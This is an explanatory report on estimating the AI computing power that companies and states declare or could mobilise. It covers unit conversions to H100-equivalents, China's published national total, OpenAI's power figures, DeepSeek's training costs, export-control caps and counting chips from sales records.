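# Estimating the computing power AI developers and states could mobilise from the figures they declare

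## What is being estimated: declared, installed and mobilisable compute

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to do the arithmetic on which artificial intelligence runs. AI companies and governments publish figures for it in whatever unit suits them, such as chips bought, gigawatts of electricity, money spent or operations per second. Rivals and regulators often want to know how much compute a company or a state could put behind a single task if it had a strong reason to, such as a race against a competitor or a decision to break an agreement. Nobody publishes that figure, and the published ones are sometimes a poor starting point for estimating it.

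### Chips, data centres and the reason for counting them

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia is the leading GPU designer, and Google designs its own alternative, the TPU. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a large amount of data. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. A large training run splits one calculation across thousands of chips, so operators connect them into a cluster and house it in a data centre, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run it. Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They give the size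 of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

The three technical inputs to AI are compute, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives practical reasons for monitoring compute. Thousands of chips in one place draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. A chip's owner can stop others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A handful of firms control the key steps of chip manufacturing. The paper also says compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", which is reasonable for a chip on a test bench but much less so for a country's compute. It warns that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, since some specialised systems perform impressively with very little.

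### Six quantities with similar names

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Declared compute | The capacity a developer or state says it has, in a unit of its choosing | What has the actor told others? |
| Installed compute | All the AI chips an actor has in place, declared or not, at their rated speed | What hardware is there? |
| Hidden capacity | Compute that exists but is missing from the declaration | How incomplete is the declaration? |
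| Reserve capacity | Compute that is idle, rented out or busy with something else, and could be turned to the purpose in question | How much slack is there? |
| Mobilisable compute | The compute an actor could put to one purpose within a stated time, whoever owns it now | What could the actor do by a given date? |
| Effective compute | Physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a base year | What is the work worth, once better methods count? |

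The same chip can be both hidden and reserve capacity, because the first depends on whether it was declared and the second on how it is used. Capacity can also be hidden without any deceit, as when a company lists only the machines it owns and leaves out the ones it leases.

Public data on the largest companies show how much these quantities can differ. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, assigns chips to the companies that control them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use, because they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Ownership figures therefore greatly understate the compute available to them. Epoch AI keeps a second dataset for this reason, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates how much compute developers use.

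Google has the reverse problem. It owns an enormous stock of AI chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares them with search, advertising and outside cloud customers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that Google and Meta each devoted only about 30% of their AI chips to developing general AI at the end of 2024. This is a guess from scarce information, but if it is roughly right, about 70% of each fleet was used for other work, and an unknown part of that was reserve.

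A chip can also appear in sales records well before it is part of anyone's installed compute. Epoch AI works mainly from chip vendors' revenue, which a vendor books when it delivers to its immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months more to start running after the servers reach their owner.

### A common unit and what it leaves out

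Adding up different chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but an asterisk marks this as the rating with sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero when a model's numbers follow a suitable pattern. An earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) rounds the rating to 4,000 trillion, with a footnote giving half that figure without sparsity. The dense rating, which excludes sparsity, is therefore 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the value of one H100e. A developer who adds up the headline ratings will declare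 twice as much compute as one who adds up the dense ratings of identical machines. Ratings also differ between versions of the H100. The version that plugs into an ordinary server slot has a dense rating of 1,513 trillion, so 100,000 of them amount to about 76,000 H100e.

Dean defines the unit differently, through total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in American export rules. TPP multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which for the H100 gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The two definitions agree for most modern chips but differ for chips that cannot perform 8-bit operations. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed for these chips, so its definition, read literally, counts them for half as much as Dean's does.

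Specialists' figures can differ by a factor of two even for well-known chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts Nvidia's later B200 at roughly 10<sup>16</sup> dense 8-bit operations per second. Dean's figure for the same chip is 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 16 bits, which implies about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 8 bits. The higher figure may be a sparse or 4-bit rating mistakenly listed as dense 8-bit.

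Even a correct H100e figure measures only peak arithmetic performance, not how much memory a chip has or how fast it can read that memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls Nvidia's H200 essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, so each H200 counts as one H100e. Yet the H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, while ChinaTalk gives 4.8 for chips of the same generation with the newer memory. ChinaTalk argues that memory speed limits most inference, so faster memory helps more than extra arithmetic capacity would. Dean calls processing performance a strong proxy for inference as well as training, but he seems to accept that memory matters more for some inference, because he uses memory bandwidth instead when he models a company running large numbers of AI research agents.

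Large training runs also depend on interconnect, the link between chips. An H100 exchanges data with its neighbours at 0.9 terabytes per second, about a quarter of the speed at which it reads its own memory. Low-precision formats further distort comparisons in H100e, which doesn't count newer chips' ability to calculate in 4 bits at about double the 8-bit speed. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would shrink the American compute advantage over China to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, and the adoption of 4-bit formats was one of the two factors that determined the width of that range.

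Software is the hardest of these to quantify. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025 because of persistent technical problems, which no one could have predicted from the chips' ratings.

ChinaTalk illustrates this with made-up figures for two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e. One has about 1.55 million chips, with the best of them tightly linked in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, mostly old or weak and scattered over many sites. The essay concludes that only the first can train the next generation of leading models. This is probably too strong, but the second country would be at a disadvantage, because an H100e total is an upper limit on what a fleet can do and a fleet of weak chips falls further short of it.

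### From a declaration to a usable quantity

Three formulas lead from the published figure to the one that matters:

$$\text{mobilisable compute} = (\text{declared} + \text{hidden} + \text{rentable elsewhere}) \times \text{share in working order} \times \text{share that can be released}$$

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{H100e} \times 1.979 \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

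$$\text{effective compute} = \text{total FLOP} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

A hypothetical state declares 1.0 million H100e, has hidden another 0.2 million and could rent 0.3 million abroad. Of the combined 1.5 million, 85% is in working order, and within the time allowed the state can free 60% of the working chips from their current tasks. Its mobilisable compute is therefore 1.5 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.765 million H100e.

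So the state hid chips from its declaration, but could still mobilise less compute than it declared. With the other figures unchanged, mobilisable compute would exceed the declared million if the state could release more than about 78% of its working chips. Finding hidden chips therefore shows an analyst that the declaration was false, but not whether the state could mobilise more than it declared.

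If the state runs its 0.765 million H100e for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the second formula gives about 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Utilisation is the share of rated capacity that does useful work, and 40% is the value Dean assumes for his projections. If the state's algorithms are twice as efficient as those of the base year, the effective compute is about 9.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. This efficiency factor is another invented number, and it grows as methods improve.

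A utilisation figure for a whole fleet already accounts for broken and idle chips, so multiplying it by the share in working order subtracts the same losses twice. The 40% should therefore refer to a single running job. The chip's rating should also match the numerical precision of the job. If the engineers train in 16 bits, the H100's speed halves, and so does the total. Rented chips may be counted twice, because a cloud company and its tenant may both declare them. Applying a single release share to the whole stock is also a simplification, since a state can commandeer a public laboratory's cluster more readily than one it rents abroad.

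Rentable chips can make up a large part of the sum. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, estimates that chips reached over a network provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models, though the newsletter calls these numbers illustrative. Rentable chips are also the least dependable in the sum, because someone else can withdraw them. According to the same article, the American company Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent that month after US officials raised concerns.

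### Who needs the estimate, and a cap that depends on it

Export-control officials are the first who need an estimate of mobilisable compute. An American rule of 16 November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s (summarised in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). To enforce the rule, officials must count the compute a company can access as well as what it has bought.

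Parties to an agreement worry instead that a limit will mean less each year. In June 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) raised this concern about a reported deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. Because chips improve, a fixed number of them provides more computing over time, so the committee wanted such deals to limit aggregate computing power. Military planners care most about mobilisable compute and the deadline attached to it. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47–0 in January 2026 to commission a report on China's AI capabilities, and that its chairman, Brian Mast, said of chip exports at the same meeting, "It is about the future of military warfare."

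On 25 August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to propose holding China's aggregate compute to 10% of the American total. The proposal cannot work without a count of compute. Moolenaar would add up the chips China makes and the chips foreigners sell to it, and use a yearly intelligence assessment to set the threshold for individual chips. He argued that limits on single chips were not enough because they would not limit the number China could have, and the United States might face "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

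The comparison in Moolenaar's letter leaves open several questions that the count would have to settle. To show the American lead, he compared 200,000 Huawei chips, the most that the Commerce Department expected Huawei to make in 2025, with the around 14 million AI chips that US companies were deploying that year. The ratio is 1.4%, but it compares numbers of chips rather than compute, and one year's additions rather than total stocks. It also omits smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, though he dealt with renting separately, through a limit on the quality of the chips.

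Those choices can decide whether a country complies with a cap. If the invented state has a rival with 13 million H100e and is capped at 10% of the rival's total, its declared compute is 7.7% of that total, and its hidden chips bring it to 9.2%. Adding the compute it could rent brings it to 11.5%, which is over the cap. Its mobilisable compute is 5.9% of the rival's total.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) opened H200-class exports to case-by-case review and capped each product's shipments to China at 50% of its US shipments. The cap applies to the flow of each product separately and does not limit the total stock. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, put the permitted quantity at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips.

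Moolenaar followed up in April with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It lowers the ceiling to 5% and applies it to China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern" combined. Above that ceiling, officials would presume against granting a licence. The bill also defines what to count much more carefully. Officials would have to estimate separately the hardware inside those countries, the hardware their companies own elsewhere, and the hardware their companies can legally access remotely. The American total would cover only hardware physically in the United States and meant for use there. The test would apply separately to processing power, interconnect and memory, so it would not rely entirely on a unit like the H100e.

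ChinaTalk's objection to the original cap still applies, since a national total on any metric does not show whether the best chips are in one cluster. Congress may never have to address that objection, because the SCALE Act may not advance with this year's defence legislation. Eastland named three chip-related bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to it in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026), and the SCALE Act was not one of them.

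## How to read a declared figure

A declared figure can be accurate and still mislead, because whoever publishes it decides what to count. An analyst needs to know the figure's unit, the numerical precision it assumes, whether it assumes sparsity, and, for a power figure, whether it covers the computers alone or the whole building. The analyst also needs to know whether the actor owns the chips or only uses them, whether they are running or planned, and what date the figure applies to. Some errors on these points change the estimate by a tenth, and others by a factor of five.

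### Units, precision and sparsity

Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) puts the city's public AI platform at more than "10,000P", equal to five million high-performance notebooks. The P stands for petaflops, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, but the announcement doesn't give the precision. The cluster amounts to about 10,100 H100e if the figure counts dense 16-bit operations, about 5,050 if it counts dense 8-bit operations, and about 2,500 if it is a sum of 8-bit ratings with sparsity. The notebook comparison doesn't settle the precision, because it implies only that each notebook performs 2 trillion operations per second, again at an unknown precision.

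Chip counts avoid the precision problem but don't account for differences in computing power between chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. If all the Hoppers were H100s and all the Blackwells were GB200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, the 7 million chips would total roughly 11.6 million H100e. The Blackwells would be 43% of the chips but 65% of the compute.

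Comparisons between chips also need care. Huawei's 950PR supposedly has 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip weakened for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* points out that nobody can verify this, because Hopper chips have no native 4-bit mode. The claim apparently compares the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the H20's speed at a higher precision.

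### China's 1,882 exaflops

China is unusual in publishing a national total. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, announced at a press conference on 21 April 2026 that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March. An exaflop here is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. His words, as printed in China Electronics News' *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026), carry the label FP16, so the precision is 16 bits. An H100 does 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit rate, which gives

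$$\frac{1{,}882 \times 10^{18}}{0.9895 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.90 \text{ million H100e}$$

At 8 bits the same total would equal 0.95 million. Readers of the English version could not have known which precision to use, because Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) omitted the label. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reached 1.882 Million PFlops* (Song, 2026), an infographic that a state newspaper ran on 1 July, repeats the March figure in a smaller unit, and its date makes the figure look like a mid-year total.

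Even with the FP16 label, 1.9 million is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. The label specifies the precision but not whether the ratings assume sparsity. If data-centre operators reported sparse ratings, the total would fall by up to half. Any chips without an 8-bit mode would lower it further, because Epoch AI counts them at half weight.

Earlier figures give another reason for caution. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that Xiong Jijun, another vice-minister, put the total at 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, so it grew 2.4-fold in nine months. China may have installed chips that fast, but officials may also have started counting data centres that earlier totals missed. An older government plan, translated by the American research centre CSET, aimed for more than 300 exaflops of computing of all kinds by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 exaflops, for intelligent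 computing. The mid-2025 figure was more than seven times as high, probably because the planners were counting at a higher precision, at which the same chips perform fewer operations per second.

A newer total may already exist. *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, an item on an obscure website, attributes that figure to the National Data Bureau, for July 2026 and at 16-bit precision. It would equal about 2.5 million H100e, but it comes from a different agency, which may count different things.

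The most misleading use of the 1,882 exaflops has been to compare them with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 uses a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do slowly if at all. The business magazine Inc. Russia made this comparison, reporting that China's AI capacity was six thousand times its Top500 total, and wrote of a "dark pool" of computing hidden from Western analysts. It acknowledged that the methods differ but thought the gap was too large to be explained that way. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 64, and dividing 1,882 by 15 gives about 125 exaflops. Particle.news' *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies* cites unnamed experts who suggest a Top500-style total of 120 to 230 exaflops, so this estimate is near the bottom of their range.

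Most of the remaining gap, a factor of about 400, arises because the Top500 lists only machines whose owners run the test and submit the result. Commercial AI data centres rarely do so, and Chinese supercomputer operators have cut back their submissions. The Top500 is therefore a poor census of AI chips, and the gap is hardly evidence of hidden capacity, since a vice-minister announced the capacity in question at a press conference.

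The total also includes little-used chips. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report from a state research institute, found that the load on AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out those built by local governments or state investment platforms. Idle centres of this kind are reserve capacity if their chips are good enough for the purpose.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI discloses its compute as electrical power. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, used the figures to argue that revenue had grown in step with compute. She did not say what they include or which date in each year they refer to. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* treated the 1.9 GW as a projection. Epoch AI treats all three figures as year-end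 values that most likely measure IT power, which is the peak draw of the servers and network equipment without cooling.

To turn 1.9 GW into chips, Epoch AI runs a simulation that draws each uncertain input thousands of times:

1. It starts from 1,900 MW and allows up to 50 MW either way for rounding, plus some error in OpenAI's own number. It also gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. The median result is 1,950 MW of IT power.
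2. It assumes that OpenAI rents almost only Nvidia chips, on contracts of several years, so the chips it added in a given year resemble what Nvidia sold that year. If Nvidia's sales in some year were 60% H100s and 40% older A100s by power draw, then 100 MW of new capacity would be 60 MW of H100s and 40 MW of A100s.
3. It shifts the sales mix by a deployment lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, because chips take time to install. A longer lag means that fewer of the chips added in 2025 were Blackwells.
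4. It divides each share of the power by the watts per chip. An H100's share of its server is 1,275 W, and network and other equipment add about 14%, for 1,453 W. A GB200 needs 2,090 W but counts as 2.53 H100e.

The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A reader can get close to it by hand. Epoch AI's model implies about 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so

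$$\frac{1.48 \times 1.00 + 1 \times 2.53 \text{ H100e}}{1.48 \times 1{,}453 + 1 \times 2{,}090 \text{ W}} \approx 945 \text{ H100e per MW}$$

and 1,900 MW × 945 ≈ 1.80 million. That is 3% above the full model, probably in part because the shortcut leaves out OpenAI's A100s, which do less work per watt. The chip mix matters much more than the rounding. The same 1,900 MW would hold about 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

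For the same reason, gigawatts understate growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the converted series, and the last column divides it by the declared power:

| End of year | Declared power | Estimated compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

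Power rose 9.5-fold in two years and compute about 17-fold. The first row is imprecise, because a figure rounded to 0.2 GW could be anything between 0.15 and 0.25 GW.

Epoch AI checked the conversion from power against press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converted the spending to a year-end rate and divided by the rental price of a chip-hour, which gave 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This is within about 6% of the estimate from power. The two methods share few assumptions, so the agreement is good evidence, although some of the closeness is luck given how wide the intervals are. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

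The spending figure also helps date Friar's 1.9 GW, which fits much better as a year-end figure than as an average over 2025. If it were an average, and power tripled during the year, OpenAI would have ended the year with about 3.1 GW. At 917 H100e per MW, that is 2.9 million H100e, well outside the interval estimated from spending.

The possibility that OpenAI meant facility power is harder to rule out. The analyst would then have to divide by the PUE, the ratio of the building's total power to its IT power, for which Epoch AI allows 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI says this reading gives "just over 1 million" H100e and considers that surprisingly low, which is one of its reasons for preferring IT power. But at 945 H100e per MW, a result that low requires a PUE of about 1.7, the top of the range. A PUE of 1.37, near the middle, gives 1.3 million, which is compatible with the spending estimate. Epoch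 AI's other reason, that the industry usually quotes IT power, is stronger, but its 90% confidence that OpenAI meant IT power still seems a little high. The distinction can matter more elsewhere. Chinese computing centres averaged a PUE of 1.42 in mid-2025, according to Huanqiu, and at that average a gigawatt of facility power leaves only 0.7 GW for the computers.

### Owned, used, running and planned

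OpenAI rents its chips, an approach that Friar calls "partnering rather than owning". For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI works from what the parent company owns to what the laboratory uses. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 69% was already running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business, without saying whether she meant half the power, the money or the operations. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's models and research take up 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

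$$5.0 \times 0.69 \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.6 \text{ million H100e}$$

DeepMind therefore uses about a third of the computing power Google owns, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. Much of that width comes from the two estimated shares, which Epoch AI admits involve "significant guesswork". Google could presumably move more of its own chips to DeepMind in an emergency, so the ownership figure is also useful as a rough upper limit on what the company could mobilise without renting.

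The word "used" is also imprecise. Epoch AI counts chips available to a developer, including those that are idle at times. It excludes the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Excluding them is right for an estimate of mobilisable compute, because OpenAI may have no operational control over them and so could not reassign them to research.

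Developers also rent from one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX, which had been using it for its own AI laboratory. SpaceX still owns the chips, so its declared capacity and Anthropic's now overlap.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity depends on a figure declared by a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked, and according to press reports, Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference between the two ratios. Epoch AI still uses the memo's figure, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW, and arrives at 1.19 million H100e.

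Declared figures exceed running capacity most when they include plans. In January 2025 OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April 2026 that OpenAI had already passed that milestone, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. OpenAI had ended 2025 with 1.9 GW, so "securing" evidently covers contracts for unfinished sites. A reader who took 10 GW for running capacity would overstate OpenAI's compute about fivefold.

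### DeepSeek's training bill

A declaration can also be accurate and cover only a small part of what an actor has. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training the V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Many press reports treated that sum as the cost of building the model, and some took it as evidence that AI no longer needed much compute.

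There is no good reason to doubt the declared GPU-hours. They amount to 57 days on 2,048 chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To do this in 57 days, the chips would have needed to run at about 17% of their 8-bit peak, which is ordinary.

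The dollar figure is notional, because DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and did not pay the assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report also states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but much of the coverage ignored this.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated what the declaration left out. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 290 times the declared training cost. They called the $6 million figure wrong and described it as the cost of pre-training alone. That description is slightly unfair, because the figure also covers the two shorter stages that followed.

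The 50,000 chips were equivalent to about 24,500 H100e if the 30,000 not broken down were H20s, each with about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed. On that assumption, the declared cluster was 4% of the chips but about 8% of the compute. DeepSeek could not have put the whole fleet into one training run, because the chips were in several places and it shared them with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used them for trading.

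A later figure that looks similar is weak evidence. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H generation. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. It is also unclear whether the unit is an H100 or a weaker chip. Liang apparently added that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips, equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's, but did not explain the four-to-one ratio. He was raising money and complaining of a shortage, so he had a reason to give a low figure, much as DeepSeek had a reason in 2024 to advertise a cheap training run.

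### What the law makes developers declare

OpenAI and DeepSeek both published their figures voluntarily. Laws that require AI developers to report compute mostly cover single training runs. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. A provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or of learning that it will. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

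Readers can infer almost nothing about capacity from such a notification. At 40% utilisation, a fleet of 1.74 million H100e working on one job would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two hours, while DeepSeek's V3 run fell below that threshold. Another European law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, comes closer to measuring capacity because it requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report that power every year. But it applies only to data centres in the EU, exempts those used solely for defence, and gives the public only aggregate figures.

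In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The order didn't specify a numerical precision, so the threshold was about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or about 100,000 at 16. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by autumn 2026 Congress hadn't replaced it with anything similar. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It requires all of them to report serious incidents and the large ones to publish safety frameworks, but it doesn't require them to disclose how many chips they have. New York's RAISE Act also ties its duties to large models.

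ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government also needs a know-your-customer scheme for cloud companies, because without one it cannot tell how China uses rented compute. The export rule of November 2026 partly meets this need, but it doesn't give officials a total for any developer.

Disclosures required by securities law have been more useful, although the law was not designed for counting compute. As SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it stated in its May 2026 prospectus that its two Colossus sites together provided approximately 1.0 GW of compute power. It also disclosed how much its GPU depreciation had increased from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI considers its estimates for Colossus relatively reliable because of these disclosures. However, prospectuses and annual reports are meant to inform investors, and private companies need not file them.

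China asks its companies for much more. In 2025 the central government ordered a national survey of computing facilities, and Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed the order on to operators in the city. They had to report total computing capacity, numbers of chips and the share made in China, for facilities already built, under construction or planned, as of midnight at the end of 31 March 2025. The resulting figures have a fixed date and distinguish what is running from what is planned, which Friar's figures and OpenAI's 10 GW left vague. For power, operators report the design PUE, which may be better than what a centre achieves in operation. The survey covers facilities in the city, so it leaves out chips that a Shanghai company rents abroad.

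## Counting chips from production and sales records

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Chinese officials published figures for capacity they control themselves. An analyst can estimate world output of AI chips from chip makers' accounts, without relying on any buyer's declaration, because few companies make these chips and listed companies must report their earnings to shareholders.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies the chip supply chain depends on. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI uses these bottlenecks to check chip counts. It estimates the industry's wafer,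 packaging and memory capacity each quarter and compares it with what the chips in its sales data would have consumed. A sales estimate that requires more memory than the world's factories produced must be wrong.

### From revenue to chips

The basic method is to divide a vendor's revenue by the average price of its chips. AMD, probably Nvidia's largest competitor in selling AI chips to outside customers, disclosed that in 2025 it sold China $390 million worth of the MI308X, a chip it designed for that market. Epoch AI puts the price at $12,000 per chip, which gives 32,500 chips.

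Nvidia sells several models at once, so its revenue has to be split first:

$$\text{H100e} = \sum_{\text{models}} \frac{\text{revenue} \times \text{model's share}}{\text{average price}} \times \text{H100e per chip}$$

The revenue shares come mostly from Nvidia executives' statements to investors, for example that Blackwell chips made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in early 2025. Prices are less certain. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for a bare chip and others for a share of a finished server. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from Hopper chips outside China through October 2025. That would buy 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

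Nvidia's disclosure of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells provides a test of Epoch AI's model, which estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the model's total is about 10.7 million and Nvidia's is 11.6 million, so the model is about 8% too low.

Google did not sell its TPUs to outsiders before 2026, so Epoch AI has no Google sales revenue to divide by a chip price. It instead uses the accounts of Broadcom, which arranges the chips' manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for 90% of this, or about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This method gives a price of about $12,000 for the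 newest TPU. One research firm put it at $8,000, and at that price the same revenue would represent 50% more chips.

Chip counts based on indirect evidence can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mainly from satellite images of two large data centres and guesses about their share of Amazon's total. A month later Amazon disclosed a figure of just over 1.4 million. The overestimate was equivalent to about 0.7 million H100e, since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound of most of its 90% intervals for individual chips and periods is about twice the lower bound.

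### The total and its owners

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100e were sold through the end of 2025, counting all the designers it tracks. More than 10 million of them were sold in 2025, so the stock at least doubled that year. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold rate held through 2026, buyers would receive at least another 25 million H100e and the stock would pass 45 million by the end of the year. Broadcom's deliveries are consistent with this extrapolation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

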